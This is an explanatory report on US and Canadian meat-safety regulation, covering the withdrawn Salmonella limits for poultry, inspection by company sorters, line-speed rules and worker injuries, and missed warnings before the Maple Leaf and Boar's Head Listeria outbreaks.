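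The proposal covered raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey. It accounted for both the amount of *Salmonella* and its serotype, since some serotypes (varieties of the bacterium) are much more likely than others to make people ill. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the level as 10 colony-forming units per gram, or roughly ten living bacteria per gram of meat.

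A total ban on *Salmonella*, like the one on *E. coli* O157:H7, would affect far more product because *Salmonella* is much more common in raw poultry. Setting a limit instead also had a legal purpose, or at least a legal advantage. The meat law exempts a naturally occurring substance if the amount present does not ordinarily make the food harmful, and the poultry law is similar. FSIS could argue that high levels of the worst serotypes do ordinarily make people ill, even if a trace of a milder one does not.

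Slaughter plants would also have had to sample birds at two points, early in processing and again after chilling, and send the results to FSIS electronically. The early samples would have measured contamination before most of the processing, a measurement the Fifth Circuit had found missing. FSIS had also considered limiting *Salmonella* in arriving flocks, but dropped the idea because the research did not support a particular threshold and many small producers said the burden would be overwhelming.

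The proposal drew 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the others came from organised campaigns. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the most disputed issues included:

- whether FSIS had the legal authority to set limits for finished products
- whether it had chosen the right levels and serotypes
- whether the science supported the framework
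- what it would cost, especially for small growers and processors

FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025. It said it still wanted to reduce illness but needed to further consider issues raised in the comments. FSIS did not say in the notice which objections it found convincing, so the notice is not evidence that the limits were unlawful or scientifically wrong.

The case for stronger action rests largely on illness figures. The withdrawn rule was meant to reduce an estimated 125,000 infections a year from chicken and 43,000 from turkey, according to NTD's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Rule to Limit Salmonella in Raw Poultry* (2025). FSIS's earlier *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* compared the actual infection rate, which averaged 15.8 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2017, with national health targets of 6.8 for 2010 and 11.4 for 2020.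 These rates include infections from every source, so they show that the problem persisted but not how much a poultry limit would have helped.

### Where FSIS stood in 2026

After the withdrawal, the Secretary of Agriculture told FSIS to find a "more effective and achievable approach", starting with listening sessions, according to Daily Intake's *USDA Announces Launch of a 5 Part Plan to Bolster Food Safety* (2025). The chicken industry's trade group praised the plan as commonsense and science-based (National Chicken Council's *NCC Shares USDA's Goals to Further Reduce Foodborne Illness*).

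A voluntary pilot followed in June 2026. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026) describes two ways for a poultry plant to join. It can measure *Salmonella* at several points along the line to see where levels rise and fall, which is called biomapping, or it can include a validated critical control point for *Salmonella* in its HACCP plan. With biomapping, the plant collects the data and inspectors routinely verify how it does so. Plants that join can ask to do less of the carcass sampling that regulations otherwise require.

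FSIS now judges a plant on its latest 52 weeks of results instead of waiting to complete a fixed set of samples. The pilot also changes this window, which starts at 13 weeks and can lengthen to 52. A shorter window reveals a change sooner, but the estimate is less precise because it uses fewer samples. If FSIS took one sample a week from a plant with a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 4 percentage points over 52 weeks and 8 over 13.

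Bill Marler, the lawyer for outbreak victims, objects that the pilot "measures. It does not decide" (Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*). He has a point, because better data alone will not let FSIS stop the sale of heavily contaminated chicken. The agency might reasonably answer that it needs the data to defend any future limit. By August it was describing a broader plan, Salmonella SAFE, that would move testing towards counting the bacteria and focus on the most harmful serotypes (ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification*). The plan is close to the science behind the 2024 proposal but omits the proposed ban. Food Safety Magazine reported that month that the plan was still in progress.

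Measurement is an obstacle for the one *Salmonella* limit that FSIS adopted in 2024, which covers breaded and stuffed raw chicken. The limit is 1 colony-forming unit per gram in the chicken that goes into the product. FSIS has since delayed it, according to Daily Intake. The agency now says that test methods it once accepted give too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination.

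False positives matter more here than they did under the 1996 standard, where one wrong result was only one of 53. When a single positive makes a batch illegal, a company can lose lawful food to each error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 batches in 1,000 exceed the limit, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 bad batches and 49 good ones.

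In June 2026, the consumer group Consumer Reports asked the department to publish its evidence about the tests (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*). The request is reasonable, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the tests are too poor to enforce the limit or the delay has some other cause. Later that month, FSIS was reviewing the data and said it would provide updates when available (OFW Law, 2026, *June Food and Agriculture Regulatory Recap*).

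## Company sorters, government inspectors and line speeds

The 1996 rule let meat plants write their own safety plans, but the law still required a government inspector to examine every carcass. A year later, FSIS began testing how much of that work it could hand to plant employees.

On a traditional chicken line, birds hang from a moving chain and pass several inspectors where the organs are removed. The inspectors pick out carcasses unfit to eat, look for visible defects on the rest, and tell employees what to trim or wash, as FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) explains. In effect the government does the plant's sorting, so the company has little reason to remove a bad bird before an inspector finds it.

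FSIS designed its pilot, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in 1997 and ran it in 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants. Plant employees sorted the carcasses, disposing of those an inspector would have had to condemn and trimming or reprocessing those they thought they could save. In the hog plants, they also sorted the live animals before an inspector saw them, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026).

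### Whether employees may replace inspectors

In the pilot's first version, employees examined the carcasses while inspectors mostly watched. The inspectors' union sued, and the government argued that overseeing the employees counted as inspecting. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., compared this argument to calling an umpire a pitcher because he watches the pitches closely, and ruled in the union's favour in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*.

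FSIS then stationed an inspector at the end of each line to look at every carcass the employees had passed. The union sued again, but in 2002 the same court allowed the revised pilot because a federal inspector now examined each carcass. The consumer group Food & Water Watch challenged the permanent poultry system, but the court dismissed the case in 2015 for lack of standing, so it never decided whether that system gives each bird a real inspection.

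Employees may therefore work ahead of the inspectors but may not replace them. This limit comes from the wording of the meat and poultry laws. If a law on AI testing required a regulator only to "oversee" developers' evaluations, a court would have little basis for ordering the regulator to run any tests itself.

### The new systems for poultry and hogs

FSIS made the pilot's approach permanent for chickens and turkeys in August 2014, as the New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS). Plants can choose whether to join. In a plant that does, a chicken carcass goes through these steps:

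1. Employees sort the carcasses and remove unacceptable birds and parts.
2. They trim and wash the birds that remain.
3. One government inspector, at the end of the line just before the chiller, looks at each bird.
4. Inspectors working away from the line pull ten birds at a time and check them more closely for visible faeces, signs of blood poisoning, and trimming defects.

Online inspectors work on the line. Offline inspectors work away from it, where they verify the plant's HACCP plan and sanitation and collect samples for the government's *Salmonella* tests.

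The 2014 rule also required every poultry plant, including those that kept traditional inspection, to write procedures for keeping carcasses with visible faeces out of the chiller and for preventing contamination throughout slaughter.

The New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS) followed in October 2019 for market hogs, the young animals that supply most pork. Company sorters examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses after it, and inspectors then examine both. At first, sorters had to cut open the lymph nodes under the jaw and feel the organs for signs of disease, as inspectors did on traditional lines. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) ended this requirement in May 2026 for both sorters and inspectors on traditional lines. FSIS considers these checks unnecessary for food safety, partly because inspectors condemn so few hogs.

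The best argument for both systems is that nobody can see *Salmonella*, so an inspector may prevent more illness by checking a plant's controls than by looking at chicken skin. But sorters work for a company that loses a sale whenever they reject a carcass. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also noted in its 2013 review of the pilots that FSIS did not require plants to train their sorters.

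### How FSIS evaluated the pilot

FSIS published its evaluation of the chicken pilot in 2011. It concluded that inspectors could examine each carcass effectively at up to 175 birds a minute, and that the plants kept their processes under control. Its evaluation of the hog pilot, from November 2014, compared the five pilot plants with 21 traditional ones. As FSIS summarises the results, the pilot plants:

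- received more offline food-safety checks
- complied better with sanitation and HACCP rules
- had fewer defects unrelated to safety
- had fewer illegal chemical residues
- did as well or better on *Salmonella*.

The first of these results measures the inspectors' work rather than the safety of the pork. The others are more informative, but they come from five plants that FSIS did not choose at random. A company that volunteers for a pilot probably has some confidence in its own controls, so its plants may have been better than average from the start. The comparison therefore shows that some plants can do well with company sorters, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if most plants used them.

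In 2013, GAO found that FSIS had not thoroughly evaluated each pilot over time, although FSIS had promised to do so when the pilots began. GAO also recommended that FSIS disclose the limitations of the data behind its poultry rule. The same year, the Agriculture Department's Inspector General criticised FSIS's oversight of the hog pilot. FSIS produced its hog evaluation after both reports, about 17 years after it designed the pilot.

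FSIS also did a risk assessment for the hog rule in 2019, using its own *Salmonella* results from slaughter plants. It concluded that moving inspectors to offline work was unlikely to increase *Salmonella* on carcasses.

### Seconds per carcass

Line speed is separate from who does the sorting. A plant could use company sorters on a slow line, and some traditional chicken lines already run at 140 birds a minute. But the two have become linked because FSIS has offered higher speeds mainly to plants that use the new systems.

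| Line | Speed | Time per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, NPIS limit | 140 a minute | 0.43 seconds |
| Chicken, waivers and 2026 proposal | 175 a minute | 0.34 seconds |
| Turkey, NPIS limit | 55 a minute | 1.09 seconds |
| Turkey, 2026 proposal | 60 a minute | 1.00 second |
| Hogs, federal limit | 1,106 an hour | 3.3 seconds |
| Hogs, fastest plant in the 2022 trial | 1,450 an hour | 2.5 seconds |

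An inspector's time per bird also depends on how many inspectors share the line. The fastest traditional chicken system uses four online inspectors at 140 birds a minute, or 35 birds each, which gives each inspector about 1.7 seconds per bird. A single NPIS inspector at the same speed has a quarter of that, less than half a second. FSIS considers this enough because employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the birds, so most will pass. That is reasonable if the sorters are good, but if they miss a lot, the inspector has little time to notice.

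FSIS first proposed 175 birds a minute as the NPIS limit. Poultry workers asked the White House to drop the whole rule (ScienceBlogs, *Poultry workers appeal to White House*, 2014). After reading the public comments, FSIS set the limit at 140 and said it wanted to see how other plants coped with the new system. The 20 chicken plants from the pilot received waivers to keep running at up to 175.

In 2017 the National Chicken Council asked for waivers that would let plants run at any speed at which they could keep control. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018, but said in the same letter that it would consider requests from more plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute. It stopped taking applications in March 2020. By 2024, plants with waivers produced 33% of the country's young chicken.

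### Does a faster line mean dirtier meat?

A faster line gives employees less time to sort each bird and leaves less room for error when machines pull out the intestines, which carry *Salmonella*. To find out whether this matters in practice, FSIS collected records from 97 NPIS chicken plants between July 2018 and July 2019 and commissioned an analysis, which L. A. Cox published in *Poultry Science* in 2021. Cox used several kinds of regression and machine learning to test whether line speed was linked to *Salmonella* on carcasses or to noncompliance records for food-safety rules. Neither was significantly higher in plants that ran faster under waivers.

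This is the best study of the question, and it counts against the idea that speed alone makes chicken much dirtier. But FSIS's waiver criteria favoured the fast plants. To qualify, a plant had to meet the *Salmonella* standard for carcasses, have at least a year's experience of NPIS, and have no recent public-health enforcement actions. Plants that failed the *Salmonella* standard could therefore only be in the slow group. Several plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute, so there is less evidence about 175.

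Plants with waivers also had to test more. They measured general bacteria levels every day and *Salmonella* at least once a week, and sent FSIS the results along with the line speed at the time. The company does most of the measuring, but FSIS checks every month that the results agree with its own sampling. If more than 9.8% of a plant's *Salmonella* tests over 52 weeks are positive, FSIS verifies that the plant has looked for the cause and corrected it.

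FSIS lacked that comparison for hogs. It had stopped routinely testing market hog carcasses for *Salmonella* after a national survey in 2010 and 2011 found it on only 1.66% of them. In 2022 it let six NSIS plants run at between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour, and tests at those plants found *Salmonella* on an average of 1.63% of carcasses. FSIS calls the two figures very comparable, but they come from different plants a decade apart, and the companies did the second set of tests themselves. The second figure may also be imprecise because positives are so rare. If each plant tested one carcass a week, the trial would have produced about 850 results and only 14 positives. The margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

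FSIS also compared how often inspectors found noncompliance at the six plants and at large traditional ones.

| Noncompliance rate (%) | Traditional, 2020–21 | Six trial plants, 2020–21 | Traditional, 2022–25 | Six trial plants, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94 | 0.31 | 5.86 | 0.73 |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sanitation monitoring and correction | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
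| HACCP verification | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| HACCP recordkeeping | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| HACCP monitoring and correction | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

FSIS concludes that, apart from recordkeeping, the faster plants often did better. The trial plants had lower rates in most rows, but from 2022 their rate for HACCP monitoring and correction was three times the rate in traditional plants. FSIS attributes the few unfavourable differences to the extra checks inspectors carry out in NSIS plants. That may be right, but then the rates depend on how inspectors work as well as on how clean the plants are. It is hard to believe that the six plants were really 19 times better at general sanitation in 2020–21.

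The table also leaves out the months when the six plants ran at the old speed. The plants had no limit in 2020–21 and had waivers from 2022. In between, after a court restored the limit, they had to keep to 1,106 hogs an hour for at least eight months. With records from those months, FSIS could have compared each plant at two speeds.

### Does a faster line injure more workers?

Slaughter and cutting jobs require workers to repeat the same forceful movements thousands of times a shift. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, meat and poultry workers develop carpal tunnel syndrome at more than seven times the national average.

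In January 2025 FSIS published two studies by Carisa Harris-Adamson and colleagues on line speed and worker safety, known as the PULSE studies. Their poultry study measured the physical demands of jobs and surveyed workers in plants running at different speeds. DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025) reports that the study found 81% of workers were at increased risk of musculoskeletal disorders. In the study, 40% of workers reported work-related pain, which was no more common in the faster plants.

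The hog study followed 574 workers at the six trial plants. At five of them, the faster line reduced the risk of these disorders or made no difference, but at the sixth the risk rose.

The studies explain these results by piece rate, the number of animals or parts that one worker handles each minute. If four workers share a cutting job on a line running at 140 chickens a minute, each handles 35. If the line speeds up to 175, each handles about 44, but adding a fifth worker brings the rate back to 35. Injury risk tracked piece rate much more closely than line speed. The faster poultry plants kept piece rates similar to those elsewhere, partly by assigning more workers.

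So a plant can run faster without hurting more people if it hires enough workers. In Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026), Amanda Hitt of the Animal Law and Policy Institute at Vermont Law objects that the plants in the study were fully staffed and that most plants are not. If she is right, the study provides little evidence about other plants, because a short-staffed plant that speeds up will raise its piece rates.

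No agency requires a plant to hire the fifth worker. FSIS says it has no authority over plant employees' safety. OSHA does, but it has had no general rule on repetitive strain since Congress repealed the one OSHA issued in 2000, so it relies on guidelines and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. Bloomberg Government reports that OSHA cannot regulate line speeds, but FSIS points out that when OSHA refused in 2015 to write a rule on work speeds in the industry, it cited limited resources and did not claim to lack the authority. A limit on line speed is a crude way to protect workers, but there is currently no more precise protection to replace it.

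### The 2021 ruling against the hog rule

The 2019 rule removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for NSIS plants and let each plant set its own line speed, as long as it kept its process under control. The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued over both the faster lines and the reduction in government inspectors.

On 31 March 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule that removed the limit. FSIS had asked the public to comment on how faster lines would affect workers, then declined to consider the comments, saying worker safety was outside its authority. The judge noted that FSIS had earlier said it could consider effects on workers even though it could not regulate them, and had not explained why it changed its position. The rule also contradicted itself by requiring plants to attest every year that they monitored working conditions. The rest of the rule,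 including company sorting, stayed in force, and the speed limit returned on 30 June.

The judge faulted how FSIS reached its decision, but did not find that 1,106 was the right number or that faster lines were unsafe. USDA OIG's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* had already examined the worker-safety analysis behind the rule and recommended changes to the agency's procedures. According to FSIS (2021), the Inspector General did not fully accept the agency's responses and asked it to clarify its data publicly.

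The union had also sued over the chicken waivers in 2020. FSIS responded by requiring plants with waivers to supply data for a worker-safety study, which became PULSE and might not have happened without the lawsuits. The parties ended the case in 2023.

### The 2026 proposals

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to make the higher speeds permanent. NPIS chicken plants could run at up to 175 birds a minute and turkey plants at up to 60. NSIS hog plants would have no fixed limit. The inspector in charge could order any of these plants to slow down if the plant lost control of its process or if inspectors could not properly examine each carcass. FSIS would also stop requiring a yearly attestation on working conditions under both systems.

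USDA (2026) presents the proposals as a way to lower food costs. FSIS's central estimates are net benefits of $184 million a year for poultry and $253 million for hogs. Even if companies passed all of that on to shoppers, each American would save only about $1.30 a year. The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) adds that permanent rules would let companies invest in production and innovation. The chicken industry also cites foreign competition, since plants in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere run at more than 200 birds a minute with the same equipment, according to The National Provisioner.

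On food safety, the poultry proposal is weakest where it extends findings from plants with waivers to all NPIS plants. FSIS says it no longer needs the conditions for getting a waiver, such as a good *Salmonella* record, because they were meant to help it find out whether plants could handle the speed. But much of its evidence comes from plants that met those conditions. FSIS replies that the plants likely to speed up are large operations much like those with waivers, and that an inspector could slow the line if, for example, *Salmonella* positives recurred. Its case for turkeys is even weaker because it relies on a single plant that has run at 60 birds a minute.

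The power to slow a line is a safeguard, but it is harder to use than a fixed limit. An inspector can enforce a limit of 1,106 hogs an hour by counting. Without a limit, the inspector has to judge that the plant has lost control and defend that judgement to a company that may lose money with every minute of delay. This takes confidence and enough colleagues to gather the evidence. Numerical and judgement-based thresholds in AI safety frameworks differ in the same way.

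The dispute over workers will probably end up in court, as the union says it is ready to sue if the rules become final. FSIS's defence relies on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that agencies need not study the environmental effects of projects they have no power to regulate. FSIS argues that the same principle frees it from analysing worker safety and that the decision overrules the 2021 reasoning. But *Seven County* concerned a different law, on environmental reviews, and a court might not extend it to worker safety. As a fallback, FSIS also cites PULSE as evidence that line speed itself does not raise the risk of injury. Dropping the attestation would remove the contradiction that the judge criticised in 2021.

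The comment period closed on 20 April 2026. That month, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment to block both rules and anything substantially similar. In July FSIS was still working towards a final poultry rule, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026). Neither rule was final by 8 September. The White House reviews major rules before an agency can issue them, and its list for that day, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), included nothing from FSIS. Until the new rules take effect, the limits remain 140 chickens a minute and 1,106 hogs an hour, except in plants with waivers, which can keep their higher speeds.

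## Two deli-meat outbreaks where warnings were not acted on

Faster lines give inspectors less time to notice problems, but noticing a problem helps only if someone acts on it. At one deli-meat plant in Canada and another in Virginia, people recorded signs of trouble for months before anyone fell ill. Both plants kept shipping meat, and the outbreaks that followed, in 2008 and 2024, killed 32 people in total.

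Both outbreaks came from *Listeria monocytogenes*, the bacterium that causes listeriosis. It grows at temperatures as low as 34°F (1°C), so refrigeration doesn't stop it, and people eat deli meat without cooking it again. It can survive for months in damp cracks and inside machines in a plant. US law treats it as an adulterant in ready-to-eat meat at any detectable level, so the legal problem that defeated the *Salmonella* standard in *Supreme Beef* did not arise at the Virginia plant.

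Meat plants often test for all *Listeria* species, because the harmless ones thrive in the same places as the dangerous one. A positive result from a floor or a machine is therefore a warning that the dangerous species could thrive there, but it does not prove that any meat is contaminated.

### Maple Leaf's own positive tests

Maple Leaf Foods made sliced meats at a plant on Bartor Road in Toronto. The official inquiry, the Independent Listeriosis Investigative Review (2009), counted 57 people with serious illness, 22 of whom died. Almost 80% of those who fell ill lived in care homes or had been admitted to hospitals that served the company's meat from large packages made for institutions.

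The plant had a good reputation. It adopted HACCP in 1999, six years before Canada made the system mandatory, and usually passed its inspections. It also swabbed its equipment for *Listeria*, which federal regulations did not require. From the summer of 2007, swabs from two production lines came back positive every two or three weeks. Each time, workers sanitised the surfaces, repeat swabs were negative, and managers concluded that they had solved the problem.

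They had not, probably because the bacteria were living in meat residue deep inside the slicing machines, where daily cleaning did not reach. The company said that taking the slicers apart and cleaning them thoroughly would have shut the plant for three days, but the inquiry also heard that the work could take much less time.

A negative retest is weak evidence that the cleaning worked. If a swab picks up a hidden colony only one time in five, the retest will be negative 80% of the time even when the cleaning did nothing. The pattern over several months is much more informative. If, again with invented numbers, a properly cleaned line has a 5% chance of a positive in any given week, one positive means little, but the chance of five or more positive weeks in 12, roughly the rate at Bartor Road, is about 1 in 5,400.

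Maple Leaf's own *Listeria* policy required staff to look for such trends, but nobody did. Plant staff told superiors at head office about the repeated positives, but the news did not reach the chief executive because people thought the plant had the problem under control. The company had also developed a low-salt recipe for hospitals and care homes. Less salt makes it easier for *Listeria* to grow, but Maple Leaf did not adjust its safety procedures for the new recipe or for the frail people who would eat it.

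No rule required the company to show inspectors its test results, or inspectors to ask for them. The plant's HACCP plan called for the swabs, but reading the results was not on the list of tasks in the inspection system that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) had just introduced. According to Manitoba Co-operator's *Listeria Warning Signs Missed*, the results were in a book that inspectors could readily consult. If so, a rule giving inspectors access would have changed little unless they were also required to look.

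The government also had few measurements of its own. In 2005 the CFIA stopped requiring its inspectors to swab surfaces that touch food, partly to match US rules.

Michael McCain, the chief executive, later told a parliamentary subcommittee that the company's failure to analyse its results mattered more than any failure of inspection. He was right that the company had the best information, but a verification system is meant to catch cases where a company misreads its own information, and this one had no step that could have done so.

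The first known illness began on 3 June 2008, and the CFIA opened its food safety investigation on 7 August. The inquiry concluded that the delay made little difference, because people had eaten most of the contaminated meat before officials knew there was an outbreak. The best chance to prevent these deaths had been to act on the plant's swab results.

### Repeated violations at Boar's Head

The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made hams, bologna, hot dogs and liverwurst. FSIS's *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) links its liverwurst to 61 illnesses in 19 states. The patients' median age was 78. Sixty of them went to hospital, and ten died.

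Virginia's agriculture department inspected the plant on behalf of FSIS under an agreement allowed by the Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962. Nine states have such agreements. The state inspectors receive the same training as federal ones, apply the same rules and enter their findings in the same database.

At Jarratt the government had the warning signs, whereas at Bartor Road the company had them. Inspectors recorded 69 instances of noncompliance at Jarratt between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with inadequate sanitation practices*. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) dates many of them. On nine days between early February and mid-July 2024, inspectors found leftover meat on equipment or other surfaces before production began. They also recorded black mould, flies around vats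 of pickling solution, blood on a cooler floor and water dripping from a patched ceiling. Similar findings go back to at least 2019.

These findings were more serious at Jarratt than they would have been at some other plants. Federal rules let makers of ready-to-eat meat control *Listeria* by treating the product after cooking to kill the bacteria, using an ingredient or process that slows their growth, doing both, or relying on sanitation alone. Jarratt relied on sanitation alone, so a dirty surface there meant that the plant's only defence against *Listeria* after cooking had failed.

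### From a noncompliance record to a suspension

A violation can lead to a suspension through these steps:

1. An inspector writes a noncompliance record. The plant has to restore sanitary conditions, and the inspector checks that it has done so.
2. If problems recur, the inspector considers whether they add up to a wider failure and, if so, raises it with a supervisor.
3. The FSIS district office can order a review of the plant's records. To help it choose plants, an algorithm produces a monthly list of those with high rates of violations related to public health.
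4. If the records look bad enough, specialist officers visit the plant for an in-depth food safety assessment, which may include intensive sampling.
5. FSIS can warn the company that it intends to take enforcement action, or suspend inspection.

FSIS can move straight to suspension if the danger is immediate.

Inspectors at Jarratt repeatedly found residue. Each time, workers cleaned it up, and the inspector confirmed that the surface was clean and closed the record. Some weeks later there was another record like it. Federal officials had also assessed the plant in 2022 and found major deficiencies in its physical condition, but no suspension followed.

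Once people were ill, FSIS took less than two weeks to go from opening an investigation to suspending the first production line. It opened its outbreak investigation on 12 July 2024, reviewed the plant's records and had a team there by 22 July. On 25 July, Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria monocytogenes* in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and FSIS suspended the liverwurst line the same day. It suspended every other line on 29 July. In its review, FSIS acknowledges a pattern of conditions that raised the risk of contamination. It does not explain why its district office had not acted on that pattern earlier, or state whether the monthly list had ever included Jarratt.

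Before Jarratt, the Agriculture Department's Inspector General had described the same problem in hog slaughter plants, in the 2013 audit that also criticised the hog pilot. Over four years, inspectors wrote 44,128 noncompliance records at 616 plants, and FSIS suspended 28 of them. The Inspector General concluded that FSIS's enforcement policies did not deter repeat violators.

The low number of suspensions doesn't prove that FSIS was lenient. The records average about 18 per plant per year, many of them surely minor, and no agency could close a plant for each one. But the auditors found that some plants had repeated serious violations, such as faeces on carcasses that had already been cleaned, and faced little or no consequence. A count of violations can't distinguish these plants from those with only minor problems, so someone has to read the records together and decide which problems keep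 coming back.

### One positive in 81 samples

On 24 and 25 July 2024, FSIS officers took 81 samples at Jarratt: 20 of product, 40 from surfaces that touch food, 20 from surfaces that don't, and one of brine. The only positive came from a pallet jack, a hand-operated truck for moving racks of meat.

Despite these results, genetic matching confirmed that packages of Jarratt liverwurst already in shops contained the outbreak strain. Twenty product samples are too few to rule out a serious problem. If 5% of the plant's output had been contaminated, 20 random samples would have missed it 36% of the time, and at 1%, 82% of the time. In addition, the officers sampled what the plant had on hand in late July, but some patients had eaten liverwurst made much earlier.

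The positive swab from the pallet jack mattered because the jack moved between different parts of the plant. FSIS's *Revised Notice of Suspension* (2024) explains that workers used it to take racks from the coolers to the production lines and to move them around one large open room with no walls between the lines. The jack also went through areas for both raw and ready-to-eat meat. Because people were already dying, FSIS reasonably treated this one swab as a reason to stop the whole plant.

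FSIS's routine sampling had done even less to reveal the problem. The agency tested one product sample a month at Jarratt, its highest frequency, and missed the contamination. If 1% of a plant's product were contaminated, twelve random samples a year would miss it 89% of the time. Nationwide, FSIS took about 15,000 such samples in fiscal year 2023, and about 28 (0.187%) were positive. That is enough sampling to track industry trends, but it reveals very little about any one plant.

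### Capture, weak authority, poor training or too few staff?

*USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants* (Aleccia, 2025) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Rosa DeLauro criticised the Agriculture Department for not acting more strongly at Jarratt. One possible explanation is capture, meaning that officials had come to serve the company's interests. Inaction looks much the same from outside whatever its cause, so each explanation needs its own evidence.

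| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials drop or soften findings to please a company, or treat it more gently than others with similar records | Inspectors keep recording violations that the company would prefer to avoid |
| Weak authority | Officials try to stop production, and the law or a court prevents them | The agency stops production quickly under existing law |
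| Poor training | Inspectors don't realise that repeated findings can justify stronger action, and better-trained colleagues respond differently | Inspectors report the pattern and their managers do nothing |
| Too few staff | Inspectors miss scheduled work, and follow-up is firmer where there are more of them | Inspectors finish their checks and the findings still lead nowhere |

Regulators in both countries already had the authority to act. FSIS suspended the liverwurst line within hours of Maryland's result, using laws that were already in place. It did not need to wait for an outbreak, because federal regulations also let it suspend a plant when recurring violations make its HACCP system inadequate. Canada's inspectors could enter plants, open packages and seize food. But Canadian rules did not require the company to disclose its results, which would have given the inspectors a reason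 to use those powers.

Capture of the inspectors at Jarratt seems unlikely, since they wrote up the plant more than once a week on average. Capture is possible among the more senior officials who decide whether to escalate. Bill Marler, whose law firm is suing Boar's Head, points to emails in which the suspended plant asked to keep shipping raw material for processing elsewhere and FSIS agreed, if it met the regulations (Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*). This could be favouritism or an ordinary decision about meat that another plant would cook.

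The records that might settle the question are not public. In its *Final Response for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2026), sent to Marler's firm that July, FSIS released 78 pages but withheld internal discussions, as well as information on the company's testing that it considers confidential. In 2024, the Inspector General began reviewing how the department had handled the plant, according to Henderson's *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation* (2024). But the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers April to September of that year, lists no safety audits on Boar's Head. Until such a review is published, capture at Jarratt remains a suspicion, with no direct evidence for or against it.

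Inspectors can also become passive without favouring anyone. In 2013 the Inspector General's auditors visited 30 hog plants and found that inspectors at eight of them did not always examine organs properly or act on violations. The inquiry into Bartor Road described a general belief that the plant needed little oversight because both the company and the inspection system were reliable. It also heard that the agency did not expressly encourage inspectors to use their own judgement or pursue anything that seemed odd to them. Some inspectors welcomed the new system because they only had to follow its instructions.

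FSIS leans towards training as the explanation, saying that inspectors need the ability and tools to recognise when many small deficiencies add up to a large one. This is plausible, but it also suits the agency, because it directs attention to the people who wrote the records and away from the managers who could read them. Sandra Eskin, a former senior food safety official at the department, instead raised concerns about communication between state and federal officials, Food Safety Magazine reported.

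The state agreement cannot be the whole explanation. Aleccia describes similar records from Boar's Head plants in Indiana and Arkansas, including a finding of "general filth" in Indiana two months before the recall. FSIS does not list either state as inspecting federal plants on its behalf, so the inspectors there were presumably federal employees. They too recorded residue, mould and insects year after year while production continued. Those plants did not cause a known outbreak, so the comparison concerns how FSIS handles repeated violations, not whether the plants were equally dangerous.

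The evidence for short staffing is much stronger in Canada. The day-shift inspector at Bartor Road was responsible for seven plants. Workers cleaned the equipment in the middle of the night, when no inspector was scheduled to visit. Under the old system, the CFIA was supposed to audit the plant every three months, but from 2005 to 2007 it did only three of the 12 audits due. Even so, the Independent Listeriosis Investigative Review could not determine how many inspectors the agency needed, because it lacked detailed information and heard conflicting views.

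Research suggests that overloaded inspectors miss problems. Management researchers Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to make them finish late. The CFIA's fish programme fully reviewed each plant every six months because research had indicated that standards tend to slip when full inspections are eight months or more apart. At Jarratt, however, inspectors found many problems. If staffing was the problem there, the shortage was among the supervisors and specialists who should have followed up.

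The simplest explanation for both cases is procedural. Maple Leaf's staff treated each positive test as resolved after a negative retest, and Virginia's inspectors treated each violation as resolved after a cleanup. Nobody who looked at the whole series of results or violations had a clear duty to act on it. Training may help people see a pattern, but they also need to know what they must do next and when.

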